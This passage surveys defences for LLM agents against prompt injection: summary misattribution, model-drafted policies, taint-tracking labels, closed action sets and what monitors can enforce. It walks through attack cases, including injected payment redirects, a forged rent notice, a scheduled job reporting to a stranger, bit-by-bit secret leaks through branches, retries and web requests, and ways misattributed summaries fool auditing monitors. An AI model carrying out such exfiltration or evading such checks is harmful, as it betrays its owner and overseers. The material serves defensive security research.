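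In one example, the owner asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. The summary then lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When Progent drafts its next policy from that summary, the policy permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

Progent's own integrations draft the policy once per session, so a summary cannot influence it. Fei and colleagues had Progent draft a new policy for each request, because agents completed 41 of 60 second tasks that way but only 7 of 60 with a fixed policy. To isolate the cause of the failure, they tried the same summaries in different positions. The resulting policy included the attacker's account in 16 of 30 trials when the summary was the latest user message, and in none of 28 trials when it was a tool result.

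Newer models usually flag injected commands when they summarise. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 marked the attacker's account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But an attacker can avoid the flag by writing plain data instead of a command. In another test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, and it states a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy drafted from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while a policy drafted from the user's words never did. When GPT-5.5 drafted the policy instead of GPT-4o, policies drafted from summaries still permitted the payment in 59% of cases.

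Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this problem. Consider a record that contains an account number and that either a legitimate source or an attacker wrote. Let P_L and P_A be the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the legitimate case and in the attacker's case, and let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that it permits a payment to the account. If the system has only the text to tell it who wrote what, then

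p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. The system's chance of permitting the payment is the same function of the text in both cases, with values between 0 and 1, and the average of such a function can differ between the two distributions by at most TV. If an attacker copies the format and typical values of real notices, the distance is zero, and the system accepts forged accounts as often as real ones. If it refused every account that comes from a notice, it would also refuse the real landlord's.

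The proposed solution gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The runtime adds an authentication tag to each of the owner's messages when it arrives, and the policy writer receives them all, unchanged and in order. If any check fails, the policy writer receives nothing and the agent may make no calls. In 40 attacked trials, 7 attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary, and none succeeded when it came from the tagged messages while the agent still read the summary. In a few trials, the policy would still have allowed the attacker's call because the owner's request had not specified a recipient.

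### Policies that the model drafts

Authenticated messages give the policy writer a reliable input, but the policy writer is still a model. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, argue against having a model write the policy. They call a model's output a security artifact when the enforcing software permits whatever the output contains. Even if the software works perfectly, its protection is only as good as the artifact.

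One study tested four defences on 15 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, and each model wrote the artifacts that the defences rely on. Progent uses a policy, IPIGuard a graph of planned tool calls, and DRIFT a planned sequence of calls with a checklist of arguments. These artifacts determine what the agent is allowed to do, so a mistake in one can let an attack through. Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. In the fourth defence, CaMeL, the model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it under data-flow rules that CaMeL's developers wrote. A mistake in the program usually stops it from running. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of trials.

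Larger models did not write safer policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models also followed injections more often when no defence was in place, and their policies did not offset this.

Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, CapLite, in which ordinary code derives the policy from the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. Any argument that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount, must match a value in the owner's request, or the owner must confirm it. The model still proposes actions, but a bad proposal cannot expand what the policy allows. In their tests, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks.

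This evidence comes from fairly small models, whereas the other four defences are designed mainly for large hosted ones. If a model writes a policy from the owner's request alone, before reading anything untrusted, an attacker can't influence it and the only remaining risk is ordinary error. In the rent test, GPT-5.5 authorised payment to the correct account in every session when it worked from the user's own words. But Progent also revises its policy after reading tool results, and even before compaction, those revisions added a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions.

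### Checking the label with a second model

Cerruti and colleagues found that an independent model was hardly better than the writer at choosing a correct memory, which weakens the case for letting a model write labels as long as a second model checks them. In their test, writers produced up to eight candidate memories for each procurement case. With eight, at least one candidate was completely correct in 54.2% of cases, but the writer selected a correct one in 23.8% of cases and the independent model in 25.0%. Always taking the first candidate would have given 32.1%. Generating more candidates did have some value, since unauthorised actions fell from 11.3% with one candidate to 8.5% with eight when the writer chose.

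A second model can receive the same misattributed text as the first. AlignmentCheck, an auditing model that compares an agent's actions with the user's message, caught the attacker's transfer in 38 of 40 banking trials before compaction. Fei and colleagues then presented the compaction summary as the user's message. AlignmentCheck allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 trials where the summary had kept the attacker's account, and in 8 of 162 where it had not.

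In October 2026, OpenAI made a more effective change to Guardian, the model that reviews Codex's actions. The text that Guardian reads began to attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues altered a saved summary so that it listed a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. The earlier version of Guardian approved the transfer in 5 of 33 trials, and the later version never did, because the runtime correctly labeled who had written the summary.

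Zhan and colleagues report the best result for a method that splits the work between a model and code. The model selects the message that best supports a memory note, and code assigns the label according to the role of that message's sender. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while task success barely changed. Strictly speaking, the model no longer writes the label, because the runtime supplies the role, but it still chooses which message to cite. An attacker who could steer that choice towards one of the owner's messages would get the owner's label.

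Citing the right person may not be enough either. Cerruti and colleagues tried deleting every memory record that cited anyone other than an authorised approver. The memory still showed permission for 5.4% of unauthorised requests, because a record can cite the right approver but misstate what that person allowed, or leave out that they later revoked it. The filter also removed many valid permissions because they cited a colleague as well, and legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%.

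### What a signature establishes

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key signed some data and that the data hasn't changed since, but it is not evidence that the data is true.

*KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models in a hardware-protected sandbox, has a planner derive a policy from the user's prompt. The system signs the policy together with digests of its inputs, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. This makes any later swap to a more permissive policy detectable. But the signature is just as valid if the planner misunderstood the prompt and derived the wrong policy.

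*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for keeping verifiable records of agent runs and acknowledges a similar limit. The system signs a report of the secrets that a scanner found in a record. If the record contains a password in a format that the scanner doesn't support, the password stays in the record even though the report's signature is valid.

If the runtime had signed the false permission for the $5,700 coffee order, the signature would correctly show that the memory writer had produced the record and that nobody had altered it, but no approver had agreed to the order. A signature from the approver on that exact order would show that the approver had agreed to it.

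The tags on the owner's messages use similar cryptography but support a stronger conclusion, because the runtime directly observes those exact words arriving through the owner's channel. They still establish only who sent the words. If an owner pastes in a stranger's text, the tag marks it as the owner's. In the health-check case, the owner asked for the job but relied on the email for the address. A tag would confirm the request but not the address, so the runtime would also have to record where the address came from and preserve that record when a model turns the email into a note.

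## Provenance labels kept by the runtime

The runtime can keep track of where the health-check address came from with taint tracking, a method from ordinary software security. The software labels data when it arrives and gives anything computed from that data a label at least as restrictive. For example, TaintDroid used taint tracking to follow private data through smartphone apps.

### Denning's lattice

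Denning set out the underlying mathematics in 1976 in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. The labels have an order, from less to more restrictive, and any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If a program computes z from x and y, then z receives the join of their labels:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label for an agent's data. An integrity label records who could have influenced a piece of data. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both is untrusted. A finer version lists the possible writers, and data computed from several sources gets the union of their lists.

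A confidentiality label records who may see the data. The simplest version has two labels, public and secret, and anything computed from both kinds of data is secret. A finer version lists the permitted readers, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

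An agent needs both confidentiality and integrity labels. Confidentiality labels alone wouldn't prevent a stranger's email from making the agent delete a folder, since a deletion sends nobody any data. If the agent had only integrity labels, it could send a secret anywhere as long as only trusted data had influenced the decision. That is reasonable if the owner intended the disclosure, but a model can also misread a trusted request. The health-check attack is an integrity failure because a stranger influenced where the job reports.

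### Why the model's own words need a label

Maloyan and Namiot give each piece of incoming data a source tag that records the channel it came through, the person or account responsible, and the device. The owner decides which combinations of person and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel, such as email, would be too coarse because both strangers and friends use it.

They write τ(b) for the tags that a piece of data b received on arrival and Π(b) for all the sources that have contributed to it. For data that has just arrived, the two are equal. For data that some process f derives from other data,

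Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

The derived data therefore carries the union of its inputs' source tags. This is Denning's rule with union as the join, and no processing step can remove a source from the set.

If f adds two numbers in an ordinary program, the runtime can track which variables it used. But when f is a language model, the runtime can't determine which parts of the context shaped a given word, so it has to treat the word as depending on all of them. Costa and colleagues do the same, giving a model's response the join of the labels on everything in the model's context.

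The rule also has to cover the text of the tool call. Suppose the context contains a note with a stranger's address, and the model writes a call that reports to that address. If the runtime treats the call as new data from the agent and trusts it, the address loses its label because the model repeated it. Comparing strings would catch an exact copy, but a model can reword an instruction or rebuild an address from its parts. Maloyan and Namiot call this paraphrase laundering. To prevent it, they have the tool-call text inherit the tags of everything that has been in the context.

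### The label set of the health-check job

Let e be the tag for the stranger's email and o the tag for the owner's direct input. The system prompt also carries o, because the owner installed it. The rule then gives the following sets:

| Step | Inputs | Source tags |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | None | {e} |
| The model writes a note about the email | System prompt {o}, email {e} | {e, o} |
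| Days later, the owner asks for the health check | None | {o} |
| The agent recalls the note into a new context | System prompt {o}, request {o}, note {e, o} | {e, o} for the context as a whole |
| The model writes the tool call | The whole context | {e, o} |
| The runtime prepares the scheduled job | Context and tool-call text | {e, o} |

The owner has not marked the stranger as trusted, so the job has an untrusted source. The wording of the note and the call does not change this. In a test with stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling code, Maloyan and Namiot's gate refused the stranger's job and accepted one with the set {o}, which came only from the owner.

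The calculation depends on the runtime recording or checking tags at every necessary point. Maloyan and Namiot list ten such points, and their test software implements five. They treat data without a tag as untrusted, so a missing record leads to a refusal. A plug-in that acts without passing any of the ten points would escape the check, so they also require a sandbox around the agent.

The set also doesn't show what the email contributed. It would still be {e, o} if the owner had dictated the address and the email had supplied only the time of day. To tell these cases apart, the runtime would need a separate label set for each part of the call.

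### Labels on a context and labels on values

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps one label for the whole context of its planner, the model that chooses tool calls. In a simple agent, the first email would make that label untrusted for the rest of the run. To avoid this, if a tool's result would raise the label, the FIDES runtime stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

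Suppose the owner asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool, gets back the variable name `#read_emails_0`, and requests a message to the colleague with that variable as its text. The runtime inserts the emails just before it makes the call. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading anything a stranger wrote, so both remain trusted, and only the message text is untrusted.

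Sometimes the planner has to know what the emails contain. It can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted from then on. It can also ask a quarantined model, a separate one that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and require an answer in a fixed format. FIDES includes the format in the label. A yes-or-no answer drawn from an email is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. An attacker could flip the answer but couldn't use it to supply an address.

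CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, labels the individual values in a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and passes untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also records each value's sources and permitted readers.

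In one example plan, the agent reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Someone who plants a message in the channel can't add a step to the plan but might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from the channel and the text of the email came from the plan, so a policy can require a trusted source for the recipient only.

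In the health check example, these labels would put the stranger's tag on the address and only the owner's tag on the daily schedule. The runtime could then ask about just the address, since it is the only argument that came from outside.

This precision limits how the agent can plan. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES's planner can read the data but is then subject to the resulting restrictions. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, but completing today's tasks from a to-do app is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

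### What the LLMbda calculus proves

These designs protect the owner only if the labels follow the data everywhere. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language, LLMbda, and proves that labels follow the data everywhere in its programs. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal model of programming, with operations that prompt a model and copy or clear its conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. A program can also run code that the model has just written.

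The main theorem is a form of noninterference. For integrity, it compares the parts of the results that carry a trusted label in two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs. Because a model's answers are random, these trusted results have a probability distribution in each run, μ in one and ν in the other. If every run finished, the theorem would imply that μ and ν are identical, so an attacker's text could not affect anything with a trusted label.

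Some runs do not finish, either because they go on forever or because a label check stops them, and the attacker may be able to influence that. The theorem therefore guarantees something slightly weaker. There is a single distribution, with a total probability of at most one, that gives every outcome at least as much probability as μ and ν each do. It follows that

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

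Here Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions, and div is the probability that a run does not finish. For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish in both cases, the attacker can change the probability of any trusted result by at most two percentage points.

The theorem holds for every program in the language and doesn't assume that the model resists injections. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proofs are about the same interpreter that calls the model. But the theorem assumes that data has the right label when it enters. If a tool marks a public web page as trusted, the interpreter will track that wrong label.

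Real tasks also need exceptions. Garby and colleagues describe an owner who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The account number has to come from an untrusted page. LLMbda's endorse operation relabels a value as trusted at a visible point in the program. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value never weakens the protection of secrets, but the guarantee about untrusted influence no longer covers that value. In the agent Garby and colleagues built, the planning model writes the endorsements into its code before it reads any outside data. An attacker therefore cannot influence which values are endorsed, but a model still makes that choice, and the theorem doesn't show that the choice is wise.

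### A day's email

The usual complaint about taint tracking is that it restricts too much. Suppose an owner asks for a summary of forty new emails, and the model reads them all. Later in the same session, the owner asks the agent to pay the rent to a saved account, book a dentist's appointment and delete an old draft. None of these tasks needs the emails, but the rule still gives each call the tags of all forty senders, because the runtime can't rule out that an email influenced it. Under a policy that requires trusted sources, the agent would have to ask the owner about every consequential action for the rest of the session.

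Confidentiality labels tighten in a similar way. Suppose the agent reads one email that the owner, Ana and Ben may read, then another that the owner, Ben and Carla may read. After that, only the owner and Ben may receive anything the agent writes. If the agent then reads a third email that only the owner may read, Ben is excluded too. The agent can't even tell Ana that the owner is running late. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses the term label creep for this problem.

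FIDES's variables would solve this particular case. The planner would pass the hidden emails to the quarantined model and show the owner the summary without reading it, so the planner's context would stay trusted and the later calls would carry only the owner's tag.

A runtime can also start a fresh context for each request, provided it keeps the labels on long-term memory. Dongol models SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page or document planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, and the instruction returned in every later conversation. A runtime that treated the loaded memory as clean would give the attacker a new chance to influence the assistant in each conversation.

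Tasks that depend on the data are harder. Kolluri and colleagues consider a harmless email that lists ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. Once the planner has read the email, the owner would have to approve ten calls. Their agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the owner to endorse the email and then carry out all ten. Prudentia also shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid opening untrusted data too early. The policy is still enforced outside the model loop, because software checks every call, and a planner that ignores the labels only causes more refusals. But if an attacker had added an eleventh item to the email, the owner's single endorsement would cover that too.

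Costa and colleagues try to make the labels more precise with a method that estimates which messages influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The omitted messages can't affect the wording of the new answer, although they may have affected which messages the method kept. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that selective tracking of this kind agreed with full tracking in more than 85% of cases, and classes it as giving up some security for usefulness.

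*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes a two-stage check for private data. Software first keeps a cautious list of the sensitive records that the agent has encountered. A separate model then compares those records with the agent's outgoing text and decides whether the text derives from them. This model can recognise a paraphrase, which string matching would miss, but the final decision again depends on a model's output.

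### Influence through branching

Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit taint, where fragments of the source appear in the new data, from implicit taint, where the source only controls the decision to produce that data.

Dongol's Tagged Branch case shows how labels can miss the second kind. An agent holds its owner's private notes and reads an attacker's email. A quarantined model uses both to answer a question, and the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants in the plan, so they carry a public label and either message passes the check. An injection can make the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain a 1, so the message tells the attacker whether they do.

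Integrity labels have the same gap. Suppose a plan archives a project folder whenever an email reports that the project is over. The folder's name comes from the owner, but the email's author decides whether the folder is archived.

The standard remedy is a program-counter label, which records the data behind the conditions that led to the current step. The runtime combines it with the label of everything inside the branch. In Tagged Branch, the condition depends on private notes, so both constants become private and the runtime blocks any attempt to send them. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel. Dongol modelled only the normal mode, in which tags follow data alone, so the leak is not evidence against strict mode. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, extends the idea to loops, so every step in a loop over emails inherits the emails' label.

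Implementing this correctly is difficult. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL even though its interpreter tracks the condition when a branch sends an email directly. Their program uses two flags, `tmp` and `rich`, which both start as true and public, and runs three steps:

1. If the account balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send an email to the attacker.

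With a high balance, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program therefore skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, `tmp` stays true and public, so the program sets `rich` to false and no email goes out. The attacker learns whether the balance is high because the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes.

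Another leak is in the ordinary code that reruns a plan after an error. Whether the policy stops an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attempt can reveal one bit of it. Because no labels cover the retry loop, an attacker who can keep triggering it could recover the whole secret bit by bit. The agent built in LLMbda keeps its retry loop inside the tracked language. It runs on simulated data first, so that failed attempts do not taint the real run.

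Costa and colleagues deliberately leave implicit flows open in FIDES because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might have read a secret. FIDES guarantees only that secrets do not flow directly into public data. Whether this is acceptable depends on the secret, since leaking one bit of a long contract does little harm, but one bit is enough to reveal whether the owner has accepted a job offer. Program-counter labels block more implicit flows but make over-tainting worse. For example, an assistant that answers each meeting request in a loop would act on untrusted data each time.

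A label on the whole context catches a decision the planner makes after reading an email, because the resulting tool call inherits the email's tag. But if an email persuades the agent not to act, for example not to warn its owner about a suspicious payment, there is no tool call for the runtime to label or check.

### Origin, harm and authority

Even a complete and correct label shows only where data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent records, distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action but provides no support for it.

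Suppose the address in the health-check email had come from a monitoring company that the owner uses. Unless the owner had already marked the company as trusted, the job would again combine the owner's tag with an untrusted sender's, and the runtime could not use the labels to distinguish the useful job from the attack. Untrusted influence can also include an injection that does no damage, as in Dongol's meeting example.

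Data from a trusted origin can still be unsafe, as the hostile prompt pasted into Claude Code showed. A user's own calendar contains strangers' text if it accepts invitations from outsiders. Costa and colleagues add that models can misinterpret a request even when all the data is trusted, with consequences much like those of an attack.

The runtime can't determine from a message's source alone what authority the message should have. In Maloyan and Namiot's scheme, a person is either trusted for every action or not trusted at all. If the owner trusts a colleague to suggest meeting times, the colleague's messages can also supply the account number for a payment. The owner may also well want to rely on an outside source, as with the landlord's genuine notice.

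Supporters of taint tracking can reply that a label doesn't have to settle that question, as long as it stops outside influence from passing as the owner's own decision. OpenClaw lacked this protection when it treated the health-check job as the owner's. When the runtime keeps the label, the stranger cannot remove it by writing a more convincing email, and the model cannot remove it by summarising the email or rewording the address. In *APPA* (2026), another design of this kind, the model likewise affects how well the agent does its task but cannot create an authorisation.

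Someone still has to specify which kinds of action an untrusted source may not influence without further approval, because the tag alone doesn't distinguish the attack from harmless actions. If the agent had only shown its owner a summary of the health-check email, that summary would have carried the same set, {e, o}, as the scheduled job. Refusing everything with that set would stop the agent from summarising email, and allowing everything with it would let the attack through.

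## A closed set of permitted actions

To refuse the health-check job but allow a summary of the same email, the system has to distinguish between kinds of action as well as sources. A closed action set does this with a finite list of permitted kinds.

Each kind of action on the list is defined by its effect, such as creating a scheduled job or sending a message to an outside address. A list of tools would be less precise because one tool can have different effects. A scheduler can create a job that writes to a local log or one that reports to a stranger's server. Several tools can also have the same effect, since an agent may be able to send a message through its mail tool, a web browser or the command line.

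A list of forbidden actions, by contrast, allows anything its designer didn't think of. Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, usually permit much more than the current task requires. For example, a token for an email account may let its holder send any message to anyone.

### Deriving the list from effects

Maloyan and Namiot use a closure rule that includes an operation in the set if its effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session, or changes something that another person or account will later read. Their list includes sending messages, making network requests, writing files outside a temporary folder, changing scheduled jobs, running commands on the host computer, and editing the agent's configuration or system prompt. They also list creating, changing, loading and running a skill (a package of instructions and code that extends the agent) as separate kinds of action.

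Software can't apply the closure rule by itself, because it can't determine who will read a file next month. Instead, the designer applies the rule in advance to produce a table of named kinds of action, and the gate refuses any kind that isn't in the table. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, as long as every operation has to pass through the gate. The table also includes reading the owner's contact list, by default at most ten times in 24 hours. A read doesn't clearly meet any of the rule's three conditions, so the rule alone doesn't seem to produce the whole table.

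Even when an action is in the table, the gate allows it only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. The table includes creating a scheduled job, for example, so only this further check stops the health-check job. A stricter table could leave out scheduled jobs.

Most skills need only a few of these kinds, so Maloyan and Namiot propose giving each skill a manifest that lists the kinds of action it may attempt. Someone the owner trusts signs the manifest when the owner installs the skill. Changing a manifest is itself a listed action, so a skill that rewrites its own code can't expand its permissions unnoticed. Loading a skill doesn't authorise its later actions. If a news skill tries to send an email, the gate checks the email as a new action.

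The manifests also follow the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline from Meta. Without explicit approval, a skill may do at most two of the following: process untrusted content, change stored data, and communicate externally. For example, a news skill that reads web pages and saves summaries could not also send messages without approval. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet tested this defence against an adaptive attacker.

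### Proposing and deciding

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give a closed action set a mathematical form, the Finite Action Calculus. It consists of a finite set A of action kinds, a type system for their arguments, a set of policy rules, and a function σ that decides each proposal:

σ(kind, arguments, context) ∈ {allow, deny}

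The context includes the user's identity and the labels on the data. The model writes a proposal in this fixed vocabulary. Software that contains no language model then computes σ. If the proposal is allowed, a trusted adapter, not the model, writes the real tool call.

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem states that no sequence of model outputs can execute an action whose kind is outside A, or one for which σ returns deny. It assumes that every call goes through a deterministic decision that involves no language model. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions, so the hard part is building a system that satisfies them and writing good rules.

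In one example, a research assistant can take six kinds of action: retrieving papers, reading them, summarising them, writing to memory, sending email, and declassifying data. A paper contains hidden text that tells the assistant to email the owner's private login key to the attacker. Sending email is permitted, so the closed set alone would not stop this. The system denies the email because a separate rule forbids sending confidential data without first declassifying it.

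A hostile email can still steer an ordinary agent with a closed set of actions to any action on the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, the action-selector pattern, in which the model translates a user's request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results. For example, a customer-service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page. Text from third parties can't influence the choice of action because the model never reads any.

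The action-selector pattern gives up much of what makes an agent useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and organises files. Its developers would have to build most of its abilities into the predefined commands, and it would mostly lose the model's ability to search by meaning. In the health-check case, an action-selector agent could not take the details from the email, but it could offer a predefined health check that reports only to the owner.

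### The argument and its premises

A closed set protects the owner from a misled model if four claims are true:

1. The designer can list every kind of consequential action.
2. The kind and arguments of an action describe it well enough for software to judge it.
3. The system refuses every action that is not on the list.
4. Any harm is visible in the proposed action.

If they are, an attacker who fully controls the model can only propose actions, and software will recognise and refuse the harmful ones. All four can be challenged.

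The list can be incomplete because some operations have effects that their names don't suggest. Reading a web page, for example, sends a request to a server. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected program reads one of two pages on the attacker's servers, choosing the first if a secret is 0 and the second otherwise. The attacker learns whether the secret is 0 by seeing which server gets the request, even though the agent sends no message. Maloyan and Namiot's list covers this case because it classifies operations by effect and counts any network request as an action. Classifying by effect prevents a designer from exempting an operation just because it is called a read, though the list may still be incomplete.

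### Arguments that can contain anything

A general shell command undermines the claim that an action can be judged by its kind and arguments alone. "Run a command" is a single entry on the list, but its argument can be a whole program that deletes files, sends messages or creates scheduled jobs, so adding it reopens the set. Restricting the agent to a few named commands only partly solves this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even if an agent may only use a command such as `find`, which searches for files, careless handling of its arguments could let an attacker run arbitrary code. `find` has an option that runs another program on each file it finds.

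A designer can replace the shell with specific actions that have typed arguments, such as "move this file to this folder". Bhattarai and Vu accept that a finite set of actions can't include unlimited free-form execution, and they regard this as an advantage. This is reasonable for a calendar assistant, but a coding agent is of little use if it can't run newly written code. The alternative is to let the code run and check its effects, such as each file it writes and each connection it opens. Maloyan and Namiot check a running skill this way, which requires a sandbox that the skill can't bypass.

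Email raises a similar problem, because software can easily check the recipient but not the meaning of the body. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose owner asks it to send the day's schedule to the owner's boss. The assistant decides in advance to read the calendar and email the boss, so instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another action, but they can change the email's text in any way. If the assistant is replying to the attacker, the body can contain secrets encoded in invisible characters. Restricting recipients to the owner's organisation would prevent that leak, but an attacker could still use the email to ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

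Templates limit what the body can contain. If an assistant can only choose among k possible messages, the text of each one reveals at most

log₂ k bits

A message template that lets the agent choose only one of 16 meeting times can reveal at most 4 bits through its wording. A free-text body of 1,000 characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 can carry 6,000 bits, enough for a long list of passwords. But templates suit only routine messages, and an attacker who can trigger many of them can collect bits from each one.

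Bhattarai and Vu exclude the email body from their system's guarantees. They distinguish authorization security, which means that the system never executes a forbidden action, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. Their system does not stop someone with permission to send email from sending a harmful one, so an agent allowed to write anything to anyone can do a lot of damage without breaking a rule.

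### The cost of refusing everything else

Bhattarai and Vu argue that every useful deployment limits what its agent may do, and that their approach of refusing every unlisted action only makes those limits explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the approach is too restrictive. If a legitimate task needs another kind of action, the designer can add it to the list.

Fixed lists block legitimate requests that nobody anticipated. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each customer's message with a list of permitted requests and executes the closest match if it is similar enough. A customer with an unusual but reasonable request gets nothing. An attacker might manipulate the comparison, but could only trigger another request that the designers had already judged safe.

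Refusals can also reveal information. In another of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injected email makes the agent try to use it. The tool sends nothing to the attacker, but an attacker who can see a refusal, for example in an error message or a public log, learns the setting. Hiding refusals from outsiders prevents this leak.

### Harm that no single action shows

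Harm can come from a combination of actions that are each acceptable. In Dongol's account-number example, the agent is secure with either the tool for reading email or the tool for fetching web pages, but the number can leak if it has both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that may only search for files and move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

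Dongol also models a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where developers share code. The owner of a public project asks an agent to look at its open issues (reported problems). The agent's credentials also give it access to the owner's private projects. An attacker has posted an issue instructing the agent to publish private information in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. Reading issues, reading the owner's code and opening pull requests are all normal for a coding agent. In Dongol's model, withdrawing the agent's ability to open pull requests as soon as it reads the issue stops the leak, but it would also stop the agent from submitting a real fix.

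Even an action that contains no private data can reveal a secret. Suppose an agent may fetch only a newsletter's web address and may not add anything to it. If an attacker emails the agent an instruction to send a secret to the attacker's own address, this rule blocks the request. Dongol considers an email that instead instructs the agent to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise. The system allows the first request and blocks the second, so an attacker who can see requests to the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0.

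This reveals only one bit per run, but permitting more addresses would allow more to leak. If the attacker could observe requests to 16 permitted addresses, the agent's choice of address could reveal 4 bits with each request, even though each request would go to an approved address and contain nothing suspicious.

### What a monitor can enforce

The newsletter example illustrates a general limit on such checks. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks a rule. The monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, not on what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

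Let S be the set of all runs that a program could produce. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run separately, which means that there is some test, ok, for which

S satisfies the policy ⇔ ok(r) is true for every run r in S

An enforceable policy must meet two further conditions. If a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too, because the monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will make up for it. Every run that fails must also do so after a finite number of steps, or there would be no point at which the monitor could act. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some specific bad thing never happens. Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and some safety properties can't be enforced this way.

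Access rules, such as "the agent never sends email to an outside address", are safety properties. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is not a safety property, because an answer could always still come later. Adding a deadline, as in "the agent answers every customer within an hour", makes it one, because the monitor can tell when the hour has passed.

Keeping a secret from influencing what an attacker sees is not a safety property either. Suppose the secret is 0 and the agent fetches the newsletter. This reveals the secret if the agent fetches the newsletter only when the secret is 0, but reveals nothing if the agent always fetches it. The difference is what the agent would have done with another secret, so the run can be identical in both cases, and no monitor that sees only this run can distinguish them.

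A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that rules out the flow along with some harmless behaviour. For the newsletter, the system could refuse all web requests once the agent has read an outside email. This would block both addresses whatever the secret is, but it would also block any later request that the owner's task needs.

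*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines the result by separating actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. An agent's monitor can refuse an outgoing message, for example, but it can't prevent a stranger from sending an email or a deadline from passing. Rules have to be written so that the monitor can enforce them by blocking only the actions it controls.

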